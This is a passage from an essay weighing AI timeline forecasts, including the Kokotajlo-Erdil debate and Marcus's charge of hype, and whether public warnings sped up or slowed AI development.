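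Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", and published it as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens when AI improves itself without extra chips. Better AI could find ways to get more out of the same computers, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably run a long way. Erdil puts the chance of that happening within three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks there is too little evidence for it. Both agree that even Erdil's estimate is high enough that a serious plan is needed.

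In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital, for example, may take years to decide who is liable when an AI makes a diagnosis. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is close to Marcus's point about Lean.

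These forecasts concern different things, so their dates can't be compared directly. An AI that matches the best AI researchers could arrive years before anyone automates plumbing. Still, serious people now expect something like AGI at dates from 2027 to the 2040s. Marcus wrote in March that even 10 to 20 years wouldn't be long, and Erdil's 2040 falls in the middle of that range. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not.

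Marcus may yet be right that AGI was not two or three years away in 2025, but the evidence of late 2026 doesn't support his stronger claim that the forecasts were "widely off". Several of the obstacles he listed were overcome in less than eighteen months, and people who follow the field closely have moved towards the forecasts.

### Right or wrong, faster or slower

The forecasts may turn out right or wrong, and the warnings may have sped AI up or slowed it down on balance, so there are four possible combinations.

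| | Warnings sped AI up on balance | Warnings slowed AI on balance |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by about 2028 | Hype charge fails; backfire charge holds and is at its most serious | Both charges fail |
| AGI takes much longer | Both charges hold, but the lost time matters less | Hype charge holds, unless the slowdown explains the miss; backfire charge fails |

Marcus's essay describes the case in the bottom left, where the forecasters were wrong and made the companies rich anyway. Both of his charges hold there, but they conflict somewhat, because if LLMs won't lead to AGI, money spent on them does little to bring it closer. The forecasters would mainly have wasted their credibility and helped spread an unreliable technology.

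If AGI takes much longer than forecast and the warnings slowed AI, the forecasters were wrong about the date but got the delay they wanted. The missed date then isn't necessarily a sign of hype. Suppose someone forecasts AGI in 2028, and alarmed governments pass laws that delay it until 2032. The forecast fails because people believed it. So far this couldn't explain a miss of several years, since even Anthropic's delay may have slowed AI by only a few days.

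A missed date is also weak evidence against someone who gave odds, and a correct date can be luck. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 in April 2025 left a 50% chance that AGI would come later. To call him wrong, a critic would need either many such forecasts to score or a reason to think that 50% was unreasonable when he gave it. Marcus's list was an attempt to give such a reason, so it matters that parts of it are now badly out of date.

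If AGI arrives by about 2028 and the warnings delayed it even slightly, then the warnings were true and did some good, and both charges against the people who gave them are wrong. Some investors may still have put money into AI because of a warning, but the warnings' other effects would have outweighed the effect of that money.

If AGI arrives by about 2028 and the warnings sped it up, Marcus is wrong about hype, but the harm he complains of is much worse than he thought. The companies will have grown rich on a promise they kept, and the world will have had less time to prepare. His advice to make calmer predictions would have meant asking people to understate a danger they were right about, in the hope that fewer investors would notice.
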